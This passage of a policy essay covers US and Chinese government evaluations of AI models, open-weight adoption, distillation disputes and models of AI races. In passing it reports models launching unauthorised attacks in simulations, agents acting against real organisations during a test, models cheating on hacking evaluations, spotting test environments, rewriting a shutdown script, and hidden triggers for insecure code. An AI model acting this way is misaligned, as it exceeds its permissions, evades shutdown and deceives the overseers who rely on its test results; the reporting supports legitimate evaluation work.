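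| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% |

V4 Pro scored level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old, on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose. It did much worse on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, whose questions CAISI and the ARC Prize Foundation keep private. This may be because DeepSeek's training data included public test questions, or because the model is weaker at these kinds of task, and the scores alone don't show which.

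### The joint test of Kimi K3

AISI and CAISI published their assessment of the hosted version of Kimi K3 on July 23, 2026, before the weights came out. They ran two tests of its hacking ability.

The first, ExploitBench, is a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It has 41 tasks, each built on a recent flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The tester gives a model the flaw and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. Early milestones include reaching the faulty code and making the program crash. The last is arbitrary code execution, which means the attacker can run any code on the target.

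The second was The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network with a 32-step attack path. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes. The table combines the figures from UK AISI and CAISI with more exact ones from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| | Leading American models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
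| ExploitBench score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Tasks with arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 20 on average | 0 | 0 |
| Average step reached on the network, out of 32 | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 6 and 7 for the best two | 1 | Not given |

The agencies concluded that Kimi K3 was well behind the American frontier but was the strongest open-weight model at hacking. They also concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone told it to and gave it initial access.

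They called the results preliminary and listed several limits. Because of how K3 was hosted, they could run only a few tests, so their estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone and is less certain than the estimates for other models. The simulated network contains a deliberate route in, has no defenders or defensive software, and does not penalise a model for setting off alarms. There were also only ten attempts, and one success in ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%, so the average number of steps is more informative than the single complete attack.

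The comparison used the American models without their safeguards and Kimi K3 with its own, which never stopped it from attempting an attack. This is a sensible way to compare ability, but a poor guide to what a criminal could do with each model that week. The public versions of the American models had safeguards against such requests, so Kimi K3 may have been more useful to an attacker despite being weaker.

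Outsiders can now check part of this comparison, because ExploitBench and K3's weights are public. The weights come under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Repeating the tests on the American models is harder, because outsiders would need versions without safeguards, and the written findings identify the models only as "the most cyber-capable U.S. models".

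### What CAISI publishes about American models

The Kimi K3 assessment appeared about six weeks after the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. In the meantime, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked officials to let the work continue. Budd (2026) praised CAISI's public comparisons of Chinese and American models and its findings on DeepSeek's security flaws, which help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. The instruction isn't public, so it's unclear whether it exempted Chinese models or officials made an exception for joint work with the British.

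CAISI appears to have published no evaluation of a named American model since June, and none of a Chinese one since Kimi K3. But with the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, it has issued ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that break their operators' rules during training or testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. It also helped Scale AI build DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it, and FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that they were generally about 50% accurate. These are a company's results, though, and don't show what the government found when it examined a particular unreleased model.

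The imbalance probably began before the June instruction. In late 2024 CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, published results from pre-release tests it ran jointly with AISI on two American models, OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The reports on Chinese models that followed the Action Plan used American models for comparison. Even so, the May report gave readers more information than they got in July, since it named GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 and included their unflattering scores along with the rest.

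CAISI is also small and unsettled. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to an Associated Press story in La Nación, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. In April it lost a new director within days, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute has been standing in. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry, while others think the closer link could bring the centre more money. A shortage of staff could explain why CAISI tests fewer models, but not why it would keep finished results private.

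### What the UK institute publishes

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes the fullest official reports on American models. It published its hacking tests of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and of GPT-5.5 soon afterwards. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. AISI has also published its own failures, including a routine hacking test in which AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In October it examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an attack of this kind.

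On December 1, AISI published its results for the two Astra models on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the result as a rapid advance since April. The network belongs to a fictional research company and took five months to build. The model starts without a login on a machine connected to the network and must recover the scrambled password of the research division's chief administrator. AISI did not plant a route to the password. Diario TI reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route.

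Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it finished, and an infrastructure fault cut off a twelfth. A typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in 12 runs is impressive but doesn't mean the model will always succeed, since a model that succeeded three times in four would still complete all 12 about 3% of the time.

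The error in the network's setup let both models reach internal services directly, although AISI had meant them to break into the outer machines first. Help Net Security lists other ways the test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects passwords, because it worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked recent security updates. But AISI thinks more money, better tools or a human helper could have improved the results.

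A private test also found a large improvement. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of Irregular's hard challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though neither solved any of the hardest class. Because the two testers used different tasks, the setup error is unlikely to explain all of the improvement.

AISI's openness still depends partly on the companies. It gets access to many models before launch because their developers allow it, so it has some reason to be tactful if it wants access to the next one. The report on GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks suggests that AISI can resist this pressure, but outsiders don't see results it decides not to publish. Zero Energy results also don't yet show how OpenAI compares with its rivals. AISI plans to test other companies' models on it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’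 British cybersecurity test* (2026).

### What Chinese testers publish

Chinese regulators don't publish scores from the filing process. American laboratories don't go through it because they don't offer their main chatbots in mainland China. As a result, there are no published official Chinese results to compare with the CAISI and AISI reports.

Research organisations publish more results. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory released a risk analysis that put Chinese and American models through the same tests, as such comparisons should. It sorted the models into green, yellow and red zones for dangers such as hacking, manipulation and self-replication. No model reached a red zone, but most were in the yellow zone for manipulation, which means their developers should strengthen the safeguards. The models tested are now far out of date.

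Concordia AI's shutdown test of a DeepSeek model is more useful today. In that test, filters cut the attempts to rewrite the script by 70%. The result is unflattering to a leading Chinese company, and Concordia, a Beijing organisation, published it under its own name.

### What a test cannot settle

Testers can see how a model responds only to the prompts they try, which are a tiny fraction of the possible ones. If 1,000 prompts produce no bad behaviour, the usual rule of thumb puts its rate below 3/1,000, or 0.3%, with 95% confidence. But that limit applies only to prompts of the same kind. Someone could train a model, American or Chinese, to write insecure code only when a request mentions a certain company, and ordinary tests would almost certainly miss it. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) similarly warned that the behaviour and security of Chinese models may differ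 in ways ordinary evaluations don't detect.

Having a model's weights helps testers, but nobody can yet reliably find a hidden trigger among a trillion numbers. Models may also behave differently if they can tell they are being tested. In April 2026, AISI found that an agent in a closed test environment could identify the institute by name, despite countermeasures. AISI has also found models cheating in all its hacking evaluations, so a high score doesn't always mean the model did the task as intended.

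Political bias is easier to observe but hard to measure fairly. CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking questions on which the Chinese Communist Party has a known position. The model's answers matched about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, so a test in English alone would have missed most of the agreement. The score measures only how far a model repeats one party's views, not whether it is neutral on other subjects or whether an American model leans some other way. It also doesn't show whether the developer trained the bias in on purpose or the model picked it up from censored Chinese text.

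The Decoder uses the Kimi K3 results to support the American claim that Moonshot distilled Claude. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would have learned little about hacking, and K3 did much worse on hacking tests than on general ones. This argument is plausible but far from proof. GLM-5.2 was even weaker at hacking, and a laboratory short of computing power might have put its effort elsewhere.

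The downloaded and hosted versions of a model can also differ in filters, hidden instructions or the exact version of the weights. CAISI tested the downloaded version of V4 Pro, so a business can learn little from the results about DeepSeek's own app, including what happens to users' data. The Kimi K3 test used the hosted service, which makes it a weaker guide to the download that most companies worried about Chinese data laws will use.

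### Science or promotion

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it was clear from the first DeepSeek report that "American AI dominates". Chinese readers have some reason to suspect that the tests are run to produce such statements. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has proposed that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese model release. A Chinese translation of the center's report appeared on the business site Huxiu in September 2026, with an introduction that dismisses such warnings as lobbying to suppress China.

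CAISI's methods are considerably better than the publicity. For V4 Pro, it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, named the American models and described how it ran the test. It also published findings that didn't suit Lutnick. V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, whereas the 2025 report had found DeepSeek's models more expensive to use than a comparable American one. Independent work supports CAISI's finding that Chinese models are behind. AISI, which has no American industry to promote, finds the same, and Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that various evaluations have done so consistently over the past year.

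The size of the lead is more open to argument. CAISI gives each of its five subjects equal weight, and V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and one of the two science tests. Giving those subjects more weight would shorten the eight-month lead, much as DeepSeek's own choice of tests did. A government could make its industry look better through its choice of subjects, without falsifying any results.

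The choice of which models to report on is a bigger problem than the scoring. A buyer can read in detail how easily someone can hijack a DeepSeek agent, but has to rely on Britain for recent government reporting on how often OpenAI's models launch unauthorized attacks, because there is no recent American report. The 72-hour proposal would make this imbalance worse if it covered only Chinese models. It would probably also produce weaker tests, since the Kimi K3 assessment came a week after the model's launch and still covered only two kinds of task.

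## How openness and secrecy affect competition for users and allies

Companies consider more than official test results when they choose a model. Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, told congressional investigators that they look at performance, cost, speed and flexibility. All three use Chinese open-weight models, according to Uren's *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (2026).

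### How published weights win users

The developer of a closed model decides who may sell it, and so largely controls the price. If a model's weights are public under a permissive licence, any company with enough servers can sell access to it without paying the developer. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains that Amazon, Microsoft and specialist firms such as Together AI can all host the same Chinese model, and that this competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing.

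In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, cost $1.20 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, although both scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index. These figures come from Luong's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China. Congressional investigators found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much as Chinese ones, though the gap is typically smaller.

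Subsidies also keep Chinese prices low. The House Homeland Security Committee says that state funds and subsidised computing are helping leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses. If the subsidies ended, American hosts could keep selling the published models at much the same price, since they pay for their own servers, but the developers would probably struggle to pay for new models.

Users also get more control. Airbnb told Reuters that it runs its few Chinese models only through approved American providers, which keep its data separate. A hospital could go further and run a model on its own machines. Anysphere built its coding model Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, so it didn't have to pay to train a large model from scratch.

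Luong argues that wide use leads to improvements, which attract more users. DeepSeek, for example, published small versions of R1 built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3, so Alibaba could learn from what DeepSeek had done with Qwen. But developers get improvements back only if others publish them, and Anysphere, for example, kept Composer 2 proprietary.

Some evidence suggests that outsiders improve published models. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) compared 189 official models with 1,792 models that others had made from them. The best of the modified models often matched or beat the originals on standard tests, especially among small models. This probably overstates the improvement, because the best of a few hundred attempts will beat the original partly by luck. The data also end in March 2025.

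### What publishing costs the developer

A developer that publishes its weights has to compete with every host that sells its model, and the hosts don't have to recover the cost of training it. The developer also can't stop a customer like Anysphere from turning the model into a rival product, unless the licence forbids it and a court will enforce the licence.

Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that new models create demand for Nvidia's chips, so the company can more easily forgo revenue from the models it releases openly. Chinese developers may also give up less revenue than American ones would, because Chinese customers are less willing to pay for software, as Luong observes.

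Some Chinese developers are now trying to recover more of their spending. The House committee reports that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. It calls this the start of a "monetization phase", following a period of low prices that it says were meant to make foreigners dependent. A simpler explanation is that the companies are making heavy losses and need revenue, though both explanations could be true.

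### How many people use Chinese models

Nobody has a full count of open-weight model use, because a downloaded model can run without sending usage data to anyone. The table combines figures from the Manhattan Institute and from Uren and Dunivin's *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), a study of scientific papers.

| Measure | Period | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads from Hugging Face | February 2025 to February 2026 | Chinese open-weight models 41%, American 36.5% | Whether anyone used the file, and how much |
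| Models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face | 2026 | 151,448, or 2.6 times as many as for Meta's models | Whether the derivatives are any good; private ones |
| Tokens on OpenRouter, all users | Week in April 2026 | Chinese laboratories more than 45% | Customers who buy directly from a developer or run their own copy |
| Tokens on OpenRouter, American requests | August 2026 | Open-weight models 60%, most of them Chinese | The same |
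| Scientific papers that used one model family | January to June 2026 | Open-weight models 44%, Qwen alone 22% | Work outside research; recent changes, since papers take months to appear |

OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' requests to many different models. Its users can switch easily, so they are probably more sensitive to price than a large company with a contract. Its figures also count tokens, not money. If Chinese models handled 45% of the tokens at a quarter of the American price, they would earn only about 17% of the spending:

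45 / (45 + 55 × 4) ≈ 0.17.

Dunivin's study has the clearest method. It searched 21 million full-text articles for the names of models, and trained classifiers then separated papers that used a model from those that only mentioned one. Another classifier removed statements that AI had helped write the paper. That left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026. Papers that used a single family of models are the most informative, because their authors had to choose one. The share of these papers using OpenAI's GPT models fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2% in 2026. Llama's share reached 12% in 2025, then fell back to 8.6% in 2026.

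Much of this change happened inside China. After adjusting for date and subject, Dunivin estimates that 37.1% of the 2026 papers with authors at Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. The second figure, which was 0.3% in 2023, is the better measure of foreign use. Researchers at Chinese institutions were slightly less likely than the others to use non-Chinese open models, so a general preference for openness doesn't explain the gap.

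These estimates depend on where the authors worked, which Dunivin could establish for only 39.5% of the 2026 papers that used Qwen. The true figure outside China could therefore be noticeably higher or lower than 9.2%.

Foreign companies also build national-language models on Chinese weights. The best-known example is Rakuten AI 3.0, from the Japanese online retailer Rakuten. A model like this could spread Chinese technology to people who never chose it, but its existence doesn't show how many people use it. Rakuten has a copy of the weights, so it doesn't depend on China the way it would with a hosted service. It would need China again only for a newer base model.

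### Did American chip controls make China more open?

Jin and colleagues suggest that American restrictions on chips made open models more valuable to China, because people can run and adapt them without relying on a foreign supplier. To test this, they counted how often developers copied, or "forked", projects on the code-sharing site GitHub in the weeks around four American policy decisions between August 2022 and December 2024. Forks of projects related to language models rose by 0.143 per project per week in the Chinese group and by 0.012 in the American group. They also compared these projects with unrelated software to help rule out a general rise in activity.

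The study's weak point is how it separates Chinese from American developers. It guesses a developer's country from the time of day, assigning activity up to hour 17 to China and the rest to the United States. GitHub's public records normally use Coordinated Universal Time. If the study does too, its "Chinese" hours cover the whole working day in Berlin and Delhi and the morning in New York. Those hours also make up 18 of the 24 in a day, so an equal rise around the clock would look three times as large in the Chinese group. The measured rise was about 12 times as large, which the longer period can't fully explain, but the result could still reflect developers in Europe or India.

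The timing of the four decisions is also a problem. Two came before ChatGPT, when far fewer people used language models, and one of those two was mainly a subsidy law for American chipmaking. The five weeks after the last decision include DeepSeek's release of V3, which would have drawn developers to Chinese models even without the U.S. decision.

Forks also don't show whether the controls encouraged Chinese openness, because they measure developers' uptake of open projects rather than laboratories' reasons for publishing. China was already promoting open source before the 2022 controls, and its laboratories had other reasons to publish, including the need to win users from better-known American rivals. Jin and colleagues describe an association and do not claim causation.

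Chip shortages probably contributed to Chinese laboratories' decisions to let others host their models, since a laboratory without enough chips to serve customers around the world loses less by doing so. Jin and colleagues find that China's output of papers on running models with less computing power grew relative to America's after October 2022, but they count papers, so some of the increase may reflect the growth of Chinese AI research as a whole.

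The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres may provide a better test of whether scarcity leads to openness. Moonshot and Alibaba rely on such centres more than other Chinese developers do, a consultant told VOA in *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). If scarcity does lead to openness, both companies should keep publishing their best weights. Alibaba was already keeping the weights of Qwen4-Max private when the rule took effect.

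### What allies can count on

America's allies have relied on American models partly because they expected a dependable supply. The Fable 5 order and the staged release of GPT-5.6 gave them reason to doubt that, and the federal review adds to the uncertainty. A Dutch bank can't see the threshold for a covered model or apply to become a trusted partner, so it can't tell whether the next version will arrive on time. Britain is somewhat better placed because its AI Security Institute tests many American models before launch, but that doesn't guarantee access for British companies.

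A buyer in this position could sign with a second supplier, ask for a right to compensation in its contract, or keep an open model ready as a backup. It is hard to show that many allied buyers have done so. Chinese laboratories already had more than 45% of OpenRouter's traffic in April, two months before the Fable 5 order, so the order can't have caused their rise. The figures in the table also don't separate buyers in allied countries from the rest. There is good evidence of complaints, including a lawsuit by Legion, a company with staff in Canada, but not yet of changed purchasing. Cancelled contracts or public tenders that required a locally hosted model would be much stronger evidence.

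Chinese models carry a different risk. A company that builds on Kimi K3 can keep its copy but can't be sure it will be able to download a successor. The Ministry of Commerce's draft would require developers to get a licence before publishing the largest models, and the House committee says that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. American policy could also delay a successor. Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K4, could slip to mid-2027 if the company loses its overseas computing power, according to a person quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

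A foreign customer of a closed American model can lose access overnight, while a user of Chinese weights may be left with an ageing copy. The ageing copy is probably the smaller problem for a translation service or a help desk, but it is more serious for a security team, which needs to keep up with attackers using newer models.

### Accusations of copying

American officials and companies say that Chinese laboratories owe much of their progress to distillation. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude linked to suspected distillation campaigns, which it attributed to Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and others. OpenAI said it had disrupted an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning and linked part of the attempt to people associated with Moonshot. Also in September, the NSA, the FBI and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency named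 six Chinese companies and said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, as ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* reports.

In July, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, more specifically accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. This doesn't fully address the accusation, since a company can change the architecture and also train on a rival model's answers.

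The dates cast doubt on the accusation about Fable, at least as an explanation of most of K3's ability. Because of the June shutdown, Moonshot would have had public access to Fable 5 for less than three weeks before it launched K3. It could have used Fable 5's answers to refine a nearly finished model, but hardly to build one. Older Claude models were available for much longer, so the wider accusation may still be right.

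Indirect evidence also suggests that distillation matters to some laboratories. Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, is late, and a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that better defences against distillation were partly to blame. If those defences slowed Z.ai down, it had presumably been relying on distillation. This claim comes from one anonymous source, however, and the new limits on computing power are likely to delay the same model. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that distillation mostly helps with the later stages of training, while large flagship models depend more on computing power.

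### How far Washington has gone

The administration has considered much harsher measures against Chinese models than it has taken. In 2025 it discussed requiring American companies that host them to guarantee the models' security and accept liability for any breach, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). An interagency committee also approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List that year, but by June 2026 the administration had not done so, because it wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026) reported.

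Kimi K3 revived the argument over Chinese open models, and in July senior officials debated sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the models' makers. OpenAI and Anthropic pressed for restrictions, citing national security, while executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared that the two companies would lock in their lead. The New York Times reported this, as summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

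*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter published by 25 companies on July 24, asks Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on downloadable AI models". It doesn't mention China, and none of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model of its own, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. The letter recommends "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" to deal with stolen technology, The News reports. By August 2, 235 companies had signed, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, notes that OpenAI was among the later signers. OpenAI's signature makes it harder to see the dispute as a simple contest between open and closed developers, although nearly everyone involved had money at stake.

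The administration backed down and turned to making American models more competitive. But on the day the letter appeared, the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. The public learned the terms only on October 20, when the order appeared in the Federal Register, according to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). Agencies had 60 days from July 24 to request an exception, so that period had ended before contractors could read the order. The order requires contractors to report any DeepSeek product within three business days of finding it.

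The department's main reasons for the order were that DeepSeek stores users' data in China and that its phone app had serious flaws. These are good reasons to ban the app, but a copy of the model running on an agency's own servers doesn't send data to China merely because DeepSeek trained it. The order still covers products that other companies have developed with DeepSeek's technology. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) points out that the Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence issued parallel orders that give no reasons.

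Private companies can still use Chinese models. The Reuters report *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) cites three people who said that in mid-November officials were considering whether to make companies disclose it on their websites. The aim was to discourage use without a ban that would anger industry or Beijing. Such a rule would tell customers something they can't easily find out, but a company may not know which model its supplier built on. Reuters also reported that a US government website had used an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations.

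The latest firm decision concerns computing power, not the models. On December 1 the Commerce Department told some overseas data centres already serving Chinese companies that they must get permission by February 17, 2027 to keep serving them.

### The case for restriction

The House committee's strongest argument is that restricting Chinese AI models would cost much less now than after they are widely used. In 2012 Congress warned about equipment from Huawei and ZTE, but small American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to provide $5 billion to replace it. An AI model is harder to trace than a radio on a mast, because people can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. The committee's report recommends banning Chinese models from government systems and federal contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical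 infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

Tests have also found evidence of hidden weaknesses in Chinese models. The Manhattan Institute cites a 2025 finding by the security company CrowdStrike that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write seriously flawed code when a request mentioned subjects such as Tibet. In June 2026 the contractor Booz Allen reported that three of the four Chinese coding models it tested wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government. Censorship training can have odd side effects, so neither result proves sabotage, but a government office would still be right to avoid those models.

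The Huawei comparison is weaker than it looks, because a phone network depends on its supplier for parts and updates, while a downloaded model keeps working without its developer. The committee itself says that replacing a model can take months, which is inconvenient but far less disruptive than a national replacement programme. Uren finds the committee's security case vague and notes that DoorDash already treats everything its models produce as untrusted.

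Restrictions on American users would also not stop attackers from using Chinese models. The committee describes break-ins at several large South Korean financial institutions this autumn, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Restriction makes most sense for government and critical infrastructure, where one bad component can do great harm. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (Remler, 2026) also argues for a course between banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks.

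### Competing with American open models

Uren prefers another of the committee's recommendations, that the United States build up its own open models. The Department of Energy has launched a Genesis Open Models Initiative, which Jin and colleagues see as a sign of growing interest in open-weight models for scientific research. A public programme has the advantage that it needn't recover its costs by selling access. Amazon's Ergo is a commercial attempt, but at release it was further behind the best closed models than Kimi K3.1 Pro had been.

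The leading laboratories want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including distillation. To get better models released, the Manhattan Institute proposes requiring any laboratory that claims this protection to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after the models pass independent risk evaluations. Developers could then plan around American releases, which are now irregular.

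The institute admits that the range of suitable models is narrow, and judging by how far open models lag in capability, there may be none. An American laboratory would have to publish a model less than about three months old to beat the best Chinese models in general ability, but the model should be at least six or seven months old to avoid giving attackers more than they can already download. Leaving hacking data out of a newer model's training, as Moonshot did, would probably help only a little. The trade might still work with a somewhat older model if enough buyers would accept weaker performance to have an American supplier.

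American developers could also make the models they already publish easier to use by licensing them more permissively. Among releases with more than 20 billion parameters, 81% of Chinese models have one of two highly permissive licences, compared with 29% of American ones. Changing a licence gives attackers no new abilities, though developers would lose some control over commercial use.

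## When disclosure between rivals lowers risk and when it raises it

Each government also uses the other country's publications to judge how far ahead or behind it is. Researchers who have modelled technology races mathematically find that rivals who know more about each other often do not take fewer risks. The effect in these models depends on what the rivals learn, how close the race is and how much a small lead is worth.

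### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

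A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, so at e = 1 losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. A large µ means skill matters more than cutting corners.

The paper works out the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices that no team would want to change alone. For n teams, the winner's safety level depends on what the teams know (1 is the maximum in each case):

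- If no team knows any capability, even its own, s = µ/(en).
- If each team knows only its own capability, s = c/(en − e + 1).
- If every team knows every capability, s = Δ/e, where Δ is the leader's advantage in capability over the second team.

Suppose there are two teams, with e = 1 and µ = 2. The table gives the risk of disaster for a close pair, for a pair far apart, and on average over all possible pairs.

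| What the teams know | Capabilities 1.2 and 1.0 | Capabilities 1.8 and 0.6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 40% | 10% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 80% | 0% | 42% |

To see where the 80% comes from, suppose the leader of the close pair chose a safety level of 0.5. Its score would be 0.7, and the other team could beat that with any safety level below 0.3. The other team would do so, because a nearly 30% chance of success is better than losing, which is worth nothing here. The leader can foresee this, so it cuts its safety to 0.2, where the other team couldn't overtake it even with no safety at all. When the teams are far apart, the same knowledge removes the danger, because the weaker team can't catch up and the leader doesn't need to hurry.

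Complete ignorance is the safest case, but it is hardly a practical policy because laboratories know a good deal about their own models. Which of the other two cases is safer also depends on enmity. If both e and µ are low, the race can be safer when everyone knows everything.

People seem to behave somewhat like the teams in the model. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that human players were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind, and that they responded to what their opponent had just done. Players in a game risk far less than governments do, so this is only weak evidence about Washington or Beijing.

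### How much a small lead is worth

Armstrong's model has no luck in it, so the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add some. Two states again trade safety for performance, but a state whose performance is higher by d wins only with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × d)).

The number m measures how decisive the race is. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time if m = 1 and 88% if m = 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners then raises a state's chance of winning by more.

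Decisiveness also determines whether it is safer for rivals to know each other's capabilities. States that know are calmer if they are far apart and more alarmed if they are close. In a very decisive race the alarm matters more, so it is safer for each state to know only its own capability. In a less decisive race, openness is safer because close rivals gain little by cutting corners, while a state that wrongly fears it is behind may still take risks. In the case the paper plots, the safer option changes at a decisiveness of about m = 6, where a state with a lead of 0.2 wins about 77% of the time.

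The paper illustrates both effects with examples from the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile production, and the United States, believing it was far behind, rushed to build its own missiles. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. The launch of Sputnik, a public demonstration between close rivals, started the space race. These examples fit the theory, but nobody has measured m for any of them, and the space race was much less dangerous than most races.

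Both models also leave out one of the main uses of information, which is to see whether a rival has stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that would each stop a dangerous race if the other did. If each can see immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a definite point. If detection is slow, both may race until disaster. But when the firms trust each other only moderately, somewhat faster detection can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first, and stopping early works again only once detection is faster still. If trust is very low, they race regardless. The paper suggests that the model may also apply to the United States and China.

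Disclosures about ability can speed up a race by revealing that a rival is close, while disclosures about restraint, such as a pause, can help to end one.

### What inspectors learn by accident

Governments could reliably confirm each other's restraint through inspections, but they seldom agree to them. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain that governments hold back because an inspection thorough enough to catch cheating may also reveal where a country is weak. The other side could then do better by attacking or building up its own arms than by keeping the agreement.

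Leaving out the discount for delay, a country keeps its promise not to arm if

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that inspectors catch one that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the value to the country of the agreement it would lose, G is what it would gain from the new weapons, and k is the cost of the attempt. With invented values of λ = 0.1, S = 10, G = 40 and k = 1, inspectors need at least a 22% chance of catching the programme in each period.

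That is the minimum level of inspection, and the maximum is the most a country can accept before the other side learns enough to be tempted to break the deal. An agreement is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. If inspectors could reach 22% only by entering bases whose layout would help an attacker, there may be no level of inspection that both sides can accept.

The historical evidence fits this well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could easily count, but not armies or air forces. Checking those would have required inspections, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how poorly it had prepared for war. Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors in the 1990s partly because the office that had hidden its weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union first considered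 "anytime anywhere" inspections of medium-range missiles, then settled for narrower ones. At one factory, a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others.

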